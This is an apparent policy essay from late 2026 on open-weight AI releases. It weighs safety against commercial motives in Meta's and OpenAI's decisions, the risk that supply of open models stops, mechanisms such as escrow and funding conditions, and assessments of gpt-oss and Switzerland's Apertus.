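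In August 2025, Brooks could still say that the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". The December results make that claim out of date for cyberattacks. They are fairly close to the specific evidence he asked for, though they measure what a model can do in a simulation, not how much harm people would do with it.

Amodei's proposals are narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He opposes banning American businesses from using open models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. The tests would check for cyber and biological risks before release, and for alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model doesn't reliably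 do what its developers intend. He also speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt weaker models developed by start-ups and universities.

None of this supports a general rule that open models should stay behind the frontier. Amodei's argument would give no safety reason to withhold the weights of a company's best model if it passed the tests, and a second-best model that failed them would still not be safe to publish. Brooks also accepts testing by outsiders before release if necessary, with the findings shared with bodies such as CAISI and a written account of the decision. He and Amodei disagree less about testing than about what to assume before the results are in.

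Critics still suspect a commercial motive. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei denied that Anthropic was protecting its closed business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

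Applying the same tests to open and closed models could still favor companies that sell closed ones. A closed model might pass because its owner monitors every user, while an equally capable open model fails because nobody can, which is a real difference in risk. Anthropic had published no open-weight models by July, and the dangers Amodei describes don't explain why it withholds old models weaker than those already available. It may have other reasons, such as keeping its training methods secret, but those are mainly commercial.

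### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Safety and commercial reasons often lead to the same decision, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they would lead to different ones. Four checks can help distinguish between them.

The company should state in advance what level of danger would stop it from publishing a model. An outsider should be able to test the threshold, as with "helps a novice complete most steps of a serious attack". "Too powerful" doesn't work as a threshold because the company can apply it to anything it would rather sell. However, a written threshold is easy to produce, and a company with purely commercial motives might publish one too.

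Tests can support a safety reason for withholding a model only if they were done before the decision. If a company decides in March to keep a model closed and tests its biological knowledge in May, the results can't have been the reason. The tests also need to fit the type of release. For open weights, testers should try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and then measure what the model can do.

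The most informative check is whether the company **releases the model once it meets the threshold**, because doing so can cost the company money. Suppose a closed model earns $500 million a year and the tests show that its weights would be safe to publish. A company that withheld the weights only for safety would now publish them. If it doesn't, it may have a legal business reason, but it should no longer say that it is withholding them for safety.

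A company can judge a model by its total danger or by how much danger it adds to what people can already download. The two methods give different answers once a rival publishes an equally dangerous model. Either can be reasonable, but a company should choose one in advance and keep to it if a rival releases first. The company deserves suspicion if it counts only the added danger when it wants to publish and the total danger when it wants to withhold.

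### Meta's framework, Muse Spark Open and Wonder

Meta passes the first check. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe Meta lists. One such route is using frontier AI to break into an organisation with ordinary security far more cheaply or quickly than would otherwise be possible, and causing deaths or large financial losses. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

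Meta's evaluators first test a version of the model without safeguards, and two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk level. Either of them can approve the deployment. Outside experts may advise, but both executives work for the company that profits from the decision. The framework also lets them consider factors other than catastrophic risk, so a model could pass every safety test and still stay closed.

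Meta judged that the first Muse Spark, a predecessor of Muse Spark Open, probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. For Muse Spark 1.1, another predecessor, Meta could not rule out the high level for either those risks or cyberattacks. Treating a model as risky because nobody can rule out danger is almost the opposite of Brooks's standard, which would require evidence of danger.

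Muse Spark Open comes from version 1.2, so its unprotected abilities are probably at least as great as those of 1.1. The safety case for releasing it therefore depends on whether its safeguards still work after publication. Meta reported that the model showed strong safeguards after extra safety training and met the thresholds for release. The relevant evidence in the model card and the promised evaluation report would be the results of testers' attempts to remove that training, since a good refusal rate in the original model is weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave.

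The order of events also matters. Reuters reported in August that Meta planned to launch more open-weight models soon. About two months later, Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had passed its tests. The plan may have been conditional on the tests, and their dates would show whether that was possible. Meta's framework calls for a prompt update to a model's risk report when a closed model becomes open, but a full report published after the weights are released comes too late to change the decision to release them.

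The public explanation for keeping Wonder closed is much less detailed. Wang cited security and performance but didn't name a risk level or a condition for changing the policy. In September, Meta had also declined to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A company following a published safety rule could have said which test result it was waiting for.

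A safety reason for withholding Wonder is still plausible. If Meta could not rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1, it probably can't for a considerably stronger model. But the extra training that made version 1.2 acceptable might also be enough for Wonder. If Meta has tried this and it failed, publishing the result would be good evidence that safety is the reason. If Meta has not tried it, the commercial explanation looks stronger, especially as Meta planned to give Wonder to paying subscribers of its Muse app first.

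Zuckerberg's own argument gives Meta more reason to explain its decision. In August he warned that control of superintelligence by a select few would leave everyone else worse off, and called for advanced AI to be "broadly distributed", as Chan reported. Two months later Meta withheld its most capable model. That decision would be consistent with his argument if Wonder's weights were too dangerous to publish, but Meta would need to show that they are.

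Meta can also change the rules. Before the April update, version 1.1 of its framework included a pledge to stop developing a model that reached the critical level and could not be made safe. The current version allows development to continue if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". By October Meta was using another name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, for the rules it applied to Muse Spark Open. Companies have good reasons to revise such rules as they learn more, but anyone judging a release needs the version that applied on the release date and a list of what had changed.

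The fourth check will probably come soon. If open models trail Wonder by the usual three to six months, one of similar strength will appear between mid-January and mid-April 2027. The thresholds in Meta's April framework compare a model with a world that has no frontier AI, so a rival's release should not make Wonder count as safer. If Meta then publishes Wonder because a similarly dangerous model is already public, it will have departed from that framework. If it keeps Wonder closed, it will have to explain what the public still gains from withholding it.

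### When somebody else publishes first

One company's restraint protects people only until another publishes comparable weights. If Meta delays a model's release from January to June, but Moonshot publishes an equally capable one in March, Meta's delay gives defenders two extra months, not five. The effective delay is often shorter than the company's policy suggests, because it ends when the least cautious developer capable of building a comparable model publishes one.

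The odds of a long delay fall quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose five other companies each have an independent 20% chance of publishing a comparable model within six months. The chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice, the companies watch one another, so one release can make the next more likely. In *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) applies similar reasoning to proposals to slow AI development, since a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

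Withholding a model can still have some safety benefit after a rival publishes its own. The two models may have different strengths, so withholding one can still keep a particular ability from attackers. Other developers can't build on weights they don't have, which may slow the next generation of open models. The company can also still monitor and ban users of its own service. These benefits are smaller than the original one, and a company that relies on them should say which ones it means.

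A closed model can also lose its lead without anyone publishing its weights. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A company that withholds its best model for safety therefore has a reason to stop others from distilling it, yet Zuckerberg has defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Withholding Wonder for safety is compatible with defending distillation if Wonder refuses dangerous questions so reliably that a model trained on its answers would learn nothing harmful. Otherwise, developers could use Meta's paid service to copy some of the abilities Meta withheld for safety.

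## Checking what would keep open models coming

A school that adopts Muse Spark Open this year will probably want something better by 2028. Meta has given no date for a successor, and it could withhold one for safety or financial reasons, or without giving a reason.

### What a developer can still take back

A developer that stops publishing models can't delete the copies people already have. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee spent seven months studying American companies' use of Chinese models, including Airbnb's. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Those copies would keep working if Alibaba closed.

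Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The developers therefore have no account to suspend, but they also owe the two companies nothing. They still control their next models, the licence terms for those models, and most maintenance. Outsiders can adapt an old model to new chips and retrain it to correct some faults, but they can't make the developer look for faults or report them. Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer has a very permissive licence, but Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that it comes with no support commitment or schedule of safety updates.

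How quickly an old model loses value depends on the work. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the length of task closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. If nobody published a better open model, closed models' tasks would be longer by a factor of

2^((4.4 + months since the last open release) ÷ 5.5)

| Months without a better open model | How many times longer the closed models' tasks are |
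|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 36 |

A security team would feel this loss within months, because its attackers would be using newer models. Airbnb would feel it much less, because guests will ask about refunds and lost keys in 2028 much as they do now. Small models for fixed jobs go out of date most slowly, which is why so many of Hugging Face's most downloaded models are years old.

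Users also need time to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. If that model stays good enough for two years, DoorDash has to choose a replacement by the eighteenth month, so one has to exist by then.

### What Meta promised and when

Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's fullest case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not sell access to models. He also wanted to keep Meta's products from depending on a competitor's closed system. The first reason weakened in 2026, when Meta began selling access to its models.

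Zuckerberg was more guarded a year later. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then, Llama 4 had fallen well behind its rivals and Meta had brought in Alexandr Wang to rebuild its AI work. Safety may have been the real reason for the caution, but Meta also had a commercial reason to reconsider, and Zuckerberg didn't specify a test that a model would have to pass before Meta released it openly.

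On 6 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually" and to keep some of the largest ones closed. Two days later, Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model. Its technical announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), did not mention open weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said in a social media post on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, though he gave no date.

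Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again as a closed model with no mention of open weights. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg wrote that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon", quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The same day, Meta promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

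Patience interprets a reversal within five days as a response to events rather than a strategy. Before the reversal, Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3 in July, the industry had published its open letter, and businesses were worrying about their AI bills. But Meta had been planning open versions since at least April, so these events may have changed the timing more than the plan.

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. Patience had wondered whether Meta would release the complete model or a reduced one. According to Lambert, the extra safety training probably lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index by only one point, so Meta seems to have kept its promise in substance, though slowly. But Meta had not promised a particular licence, and developers who expected Glimmer's permissive terms got the more restrictive Muse Model License.

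Siegler, in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, suspects that Meta would have said much less about openness if it had been in the lead. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company was trying to regain momentum. Trailing its rivals can't be the whole explanation, because Meta was also behind in April, when it released Muse Spark as a closed model. The events of 2026 better fit a narrower pattern, in which Meta opened models that already had open competitors of similar strength and kept Wonder closed because it had none. Siegler guessed in August that if Meta's next top model matched the frontier, Meta would keep it closed and use it to train a weaker open one. The first half of that guess fits what Meta did with Wonder.

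Three releases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Meta's next large open model will follow strong open models from other companies. Users should also plan for gaps, since sixteen months passed between Llama 4, in April 2025, and Muse Glimmer. Meta's finances could lengthen the next gap. Open weights bring in no direct revenue, and according to Patience, Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was 91% lower than a year earlier.

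### How other suppliers have done

Promises from other companies have had mixed results too.

| Announcement | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta previews Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | Never published |
| Meta says the Muse family will include open models | 8 April 2026 | First one after 124 days |
| Meta promises a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" | 10 August 2026 | Published after 66 days |
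| xAI promises Grok 2 once Grok 3 is stable, probably within a few months | February 2025 | Published in August 2025 |
| Mistral announces Large 4 before its weights are ready | October 2026 | Published later that month |

When Elon Musk's company xAI published the Grok 2 weights, Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Anyone who plans to rely on xAI should check whether it met that date, which is easy to do because the promise was specific. The wait for the weights of Mistral's Large 4 was short. Lambert noted on 17 October that they were not yet out, and The Next Web reported their release before the end of the month.

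Alibaba changed course without breaking any dated promise. In spring 2026 it kept its most powerful new Qwen models closed, which Axios described as a reversal of its open-source approach. By August, Reuters was listing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models. A customer who relied only on Alibaba's record up to 2025, or only on its decisions that spring, would have wrongly predicted what it did next.

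Licences can tighten while releases continue. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, lists new conditions from Moonshot and Mistral, though DeepSeek became more permissive. Lambert explains that developers use revenue thresholds to get a share of what hosting companies earn from their models. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects more of this and thinks Chinese laboratories could start charging cloud platforms to host open-weight models. People who run their own copies might not notice a change, but a school that rents from a host would probably pay more.

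### Whether competition is a better guarantee

Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that nobody needs a promise from Meta as long as several companies compete. A promise is easy to break, but a company that stops publishing drives developers to its rivals' models, and it loses those developers' improvements and its influence over the tools they use. Alderson makes a related argument, based on the economic theory of contestable markets, that open models hold down closed models' prices even if few customers switch.

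The record supports this reply fairly well. When Meta stopped publishing its best models, Chinese laboratories continued, and most of Llama's customers on OpenRouter had already found replacements. Competition from those laboratories also seems to have helped bring Meta back, and it did more for users than any promise Meta made in 2024 or 2025.

The argument that having many suppliers keeps open models coming works only if the suppliers would stop for separate reasons. In an invented example, five companies publish strong open models, and each has an independent 20% chance of stopping within a year. The chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance of an event that stops them all at once, the total chance rises to just over 5%, more than 150 times as high. A sixth company exposed to the same event would barely reduce it. An assessor should therefore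 ask what the suppliers have in common as well as how many there are.

Many of the strongest open models come from China. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relied on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. If the Chinese government lost interest in open models, several developers could stop releasing them at the same time. The Committee adds that the government has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

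China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption protects models that users already have, but releasing a new model would presumably require a simplified licence, which officials could grant quickly or delay. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the proposal, so releases did not stop immediately.

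American policy could slow the same laboratories. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. With yearly instead of six-monthly releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, even if the company never stopped publishing.

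The House committees' proposals would affect demand. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the committees' chairs, both Republicans, recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days, so a ban would have set a federal contractor back by about that much. The setback would probably have been greater before Meta's October release.

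The chairs compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The models would be as hard to remove, and perhaps harder, because companies can rename and adapt a model until nobody knows where it came from. The comparison is weaker on supply, because companies that already have the weights depend on Chinese developers mainly for the next version.

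Some shocks would also create new supply. A ban on Chinese models would give American developers more customers, and Meta and Amazon both published large open models in the last quarter of 2026. Competition therefore protects well against a change of strategy by one company, and partly against a change by one government. It would help least if developers everywhere stopped releasing open models for the same reason, for example because the models had become too dangerous to publish or too expensive to give away. Alderson fears that rising training costs could leave only a handful of developers, or lead China to merge its laboratories as it merged its train makers.

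### What could bind a supplier

A company could make its promises harder to break. Each of the five methods below has some precedent, mostly from outside AI.

**With a dated release schedule**, users know when they will get a particular model. The Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, works this way for software. The developer publishes the code with limits on commercial use, and each version automatically becomes open source on a preset date, at most four years later. The developer doesn't have to act again because people already have the code. A company with a closed model would still have to release the weights, and four years would be far too long to wait. The company could also evade the schedule by publishing a reduced version or adding a restrictive licence, so its promise should name the exact model and the licence terms. Meta promised "a version" of Muse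 Spark 1.2 without specifying which version or on what terms.

**Escrow** removes the need to trust the developer to release the weights itself. The developer deposits them with an independent agent, who publishes them if the developer misses a date, goes bankrupt or drops the model. Business customers have long used escrow for software code. An agreement over Qt, a toolkit for building applications, has a similar effect. Since 1998, a foundation set up with KDE, a free-software project, has had the right to release Qt under a very permissive licence if Qt's owner stops publishing a free version for twelve months. The agreement survived several changes of owner. In April 2020, KDE's representatives reported that the current owner was considering restricting new versions to paying customers for the first twelve months, the full delay the agreement allows.

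An AI company could cheat more simply by depositing a weaker model than the one it sells. To detect this, the escrow agent would have to run the deposited weights and compare their answers with those of the paid service. Escrow also needs an exception for weights that turn out to be dangerous. Outside testers should decide when it applies, or the company could use it whenever publishing became inconvenient.

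**Charter duties** are commitments in a company's founding documents, which could include releasing open models. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, OpenAI said it would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which left OpenAI to decide when that was. A stricter duty could require publication within a year unless testers found a specific danger, but someone would still need the right to enforce it. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose, but the public can't. Owners with enough votes can also amend the charter.

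**Outside seats in governance** give someone other than the executives a say. In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. Patience calls this a meaningful concession from a founder-controlled company and thinks it seems designed to reassure businesses that Meta's openness will be more predictable. As Zuckerberg described it, the directors' power is mainly to stop unsafe releases. They can't make Meta publish a model that meets the criteria, and Zuckerberg controls enough votes to replace them. Meta reported in October that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds, but did not mention the directors in its announcement. The foundation for Qt gives outsiders more power, because KDE's representatives can act when the owner fails to publish.

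**Conditions on public funding** are the only method of the five that could also pay for the next model. In 1996 the main funders of the Human Genome Project agreed that laboratories should publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours, so researchers everywhere could use them before the genome was finished. A government could require any company that trains a model with public money to publish the weights, data and code. The American open-weight initiative that the House chairs want would be an obvious place to start. Switzerland has already paid for an open model, Apertus.

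A company could take the grant for a small model and train its best one with its own money. To prevent this, the condition could cover every model that benefits from the subsidised chips or research, though some companies would then refuse the grant. Governments also have to enforce their conditions. A 1980 US law lets federal agencies require wider licensing of inventions made with public money if the owner fails to make them available, but no agency used that power in the law's first forty years. A grant lasts only as long as its budget, so a school counting on a publicly funded successor in 2028 should check whether anyone has agreed to pay for it.

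## Two full assessments, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland's public universities built their own open model, Apertus, so the country got one without attaching conditions to a company's grant. They released it on 2 September 2025, four weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss. Both models have the same licence, but OpenAI kept much stronger models closed, while the Swiss team published nearly everything it had. The nine-item checklist gives very different results for the two models.

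### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a separate usage policy, which an institution's lawyers would want to read. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought the licence left "essentially no restrictions".

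People who want to study the models get much less. OpenAI did not release the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes it only as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The published code helps people run the models but doesn't show how OpenAI trained them.

Both models are cheap to run. The larger has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stores the weights in a 4-bit format, so the model runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model needs 16 GB, which many laptops have. People could also rent the models from several hosts, including Amazon and Microsoft, from the day of release.

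Estimates of the lag depend on who did the testing. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, its closed model from April 2025, which would put the lag at under four months. The lag was at least 186 days on Epoch AI's index. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI declined to compare its models with Chinese open ones. Interconnects later placed gpt-oss-120b slightly behind MiniMax M2, then the leading Chinese open model on the Artificial Analysis index.

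OpenAI's comparisons with its own models went out of date within two days, because it released GPT-5 on 7 August (Open Future, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025). The gap has widened since then. By 3 December 2026, 671 days had passed since OpenAI first offered a closed model as good as gpt-oss-120b on Epoch's index. OpenAI's safety ratings also show the gap. Its Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for dangerous abilities and a "Critical" level above it. OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below High even after hostile training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the first of the company's models to reach that level.

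Adoption has been strong. Lambert and Brand counted 68.3 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 37.8 million of gpt-oss-120b up to 23 May 2026. Each was the most downloaded model in its size class, and gpt-oss-120b had about six times as many downloads as the runner-up in its class, an older Mistral model. Download counts are weak evidence of how much people benefited. The benefits were probably largest for people who needed an American model, a simple licence or a model that fits on one chip.

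OpenAI expected to benefit from the release in several ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and Goldman describes the release as a response to growing competition from them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the models complementary to its other products. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the company's new chip. A public model suits that purpose because rival chip makers can run it too. None of these benefits prevents users from switching to other models.

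Users control only their own copies of gpt-oss. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models for 100,000 academic researchers, according to its list of releases. Those models are far stronger than gpt-oss, but the researchers can use them only on OpenAI's servers and with its permission.

### What OpenAI tested before the release

OpenAI's staff first tried to remove the models' safeguards, as an attacker might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and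 find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below High for biological risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High either. These tests suited an open-weight release and came before the final decision. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI announced the project in March 2025 and postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns. thezvi noted that Meta and DeepSeek had released models without visibly asking what malicious fine-tuning could do.

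The results do less to justify OpenAI's decision to keep o3 closed. If o3 was below the High level, its danger was not an obvious reason to withhold it. OpenAI could answer that o3 might have crossed the threshold after the same hostile training, and an assessor would need the results of that test to decide. OpenAI also had a commercial reason. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said the company had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without revealing the techniques behind its best ones. The safety reason is much stronger for Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

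Sixteen months after gpt-oss was released, there is no sign of a successor. The original announcement gave no date for another model, and none of the nine entries in OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 is an open-weight model. In a thread on the company's forum, *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, users have asked for an open-weight model trained on GPT-5.5's answers. The best American open model on Raschka's index in early December was Amazon's Ergo, so if OpenAI did publish a successor without attracting much attention, it was probably weaker than Ergo.

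OpenAI allowed some outside scrutiny. Three independent expert groups reviewed its hostile training method and recommended changes. OpenAI says it adopted many of them, and its full model card has separate sections for the recommendations it implemented and those it did not. The reviewers had no power to stop the release. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems, and promised to publish a report and a set of test data based on the findings. An assessor should check whether OpenAI published both.

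### Switzerland's Apertus

Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer. The wider project, the Swiss AI Initiative, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, later gave it CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* also mentions donations and money from industry partners.

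The first version of Apertus came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and the initiative's strategic partner. The team also published the training data, the code, the training recipes and copies of the model saved during training, which let outsiders check how the model changed. Within days, the OSAI Index (2025), an independent register of how open AI models are, had links to some of the data, including a list of websites that had blocked web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Mozilla found in August 2026 that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

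Apertus is slightly harder to download than gpt-oss. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, people who want the current version from Hugging Face have to log in, share an email address and accept an acceptable-use policy along with the licence. Although Apertus offers far more to researchers who want to study a model, it is slightly less suitable for someone who just wants a file without conditions.

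Apertus also costs more to run at full quality. The larger model takes up 140 GB, and the team's sample instructions split it across four chips. It uses all 70 billion weights for every token, about 14 times as many as gpt-oss-120b uses. Users can compress it, and the team has released 16 compact models called Apertus Mini. People who don't want to run it themselves can try it free through Public AI, which describes its service in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

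Apertus was well behind the frontier from the start. One practitioner, Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss AI company Artificialy, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (quoted in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The team's own benchmarks show the original 70-billion-weight model well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

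Apertus did much better in languages. About 40% of its training text was not in English, and the text covered some 1,800 languages, including Romansh. Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) found in *Apertus* that, on multilingual tests, the model rivalled or surpassed some open-weight models and came close to the best fully open ones. They built the model, so independent results would be better evidence.

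The current version, Apertus 1.5, dates from 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio, reason before it answers, and handle documents four times as long as the previous version could. Artificialy found it much improved but still behind other open-weight models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it in a search tool for citizens' questions. Its answers were more useful than before but too often included statements the sources did not support. Liip has not used Apertus in any client project.

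### Who uses Apertus and who decides its future

According to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, people had downloaded Apertus more than six million times by late October 2026, and it had overtaken the French company Mistral. The second claim can't be true of total downloads, since Lambert and Brand had counted 124 million for Mistral by January. From each model's release to the latest count, gpt-oss averaged about 25 times as many downloads a day as Apertus.

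There is better evidence of what Apertus users gained, though it covers few people. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivatives. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. CSCS (2026) reports that journalists at the Basel news site Bajour use a search tool built on Apertus to compare politicians' statements with what they did later, which would otherwise take days. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly which data the model was trained on, and they could not have found that out for gpt-oss.

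Apertus has only recently come into wider use. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, in September 2026, which gave the Apertus developers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Another organisation, Current AI, chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The criteria were the origin of the data, openness, governance and languages, so the choice doesn't show that Apertus was the most capable model.

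Switzerland mostly gets expertise and independence for its money. Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, one of the project's leaders, argues that without such a model the country would have no control over its AI future, because foreign companies could cut off access overnight. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits Apertus with reducing dependence on foreign models and building local skills, but says Switzerland has not achieved full sovereignty in AI.

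The difference in computing power supports that caution. If each chip in Alps does roughly the work of an H100, the 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for research and training could have supplied the Swiss initiative's first 10 million chip-hours in about eleven and a half hours. Publishing every detail of Apertus therefore gives other researchers much control over models like Apertus but almost none over frontier models.

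Bosselut leads the project with Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Researchers can compete for time on Alps by answering the initiative's calls for projects. Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how much of this public resource Apertus should get. The ETH Board, whose members the Swiss government appoints, sits above the project's leaders. Citizens therefore have indirect influence, but people who use Apertus have no vote on what the team builds next.

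The initiative doesn't sell a stronger closed model, so it doesn't have to justify withholding one, but it does have to show that publishing Apertus is safe. The model card for Apertus 1.5 lists a test of weapons-related knowledge but leaves the results to a technical report, which the team promised within weeks. The card mentions nothing like OpenAI's hostile training. Apertus is probably less dangerous than gpt-oss because it is less capable, but the Swiss team hasn't reported measuring that danger the way OpenAI did.

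Apertus has a clearer future than gpt-oss. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027 and says it will publish new weights at least twice a year, partly so that it can act on people's requests to remove their data. On that schedule, the next weights are due by late January 2027. Removals take effect only for users who install the new weights. The ETH Board's grant averages only CHF 5 million a year and ends in 2028.

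Outsiders have already used the published records to find a fault. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) applies it to the Swiss summary. It gives full marks for public data sources but almost none for crawled data, because the summary mentions crawlers without explaining how the team used them.

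| | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 1.5** | 54% (C) | 61% (C+) |
| **GPT-5.5** | 68% (C+) | 48% (D+) |

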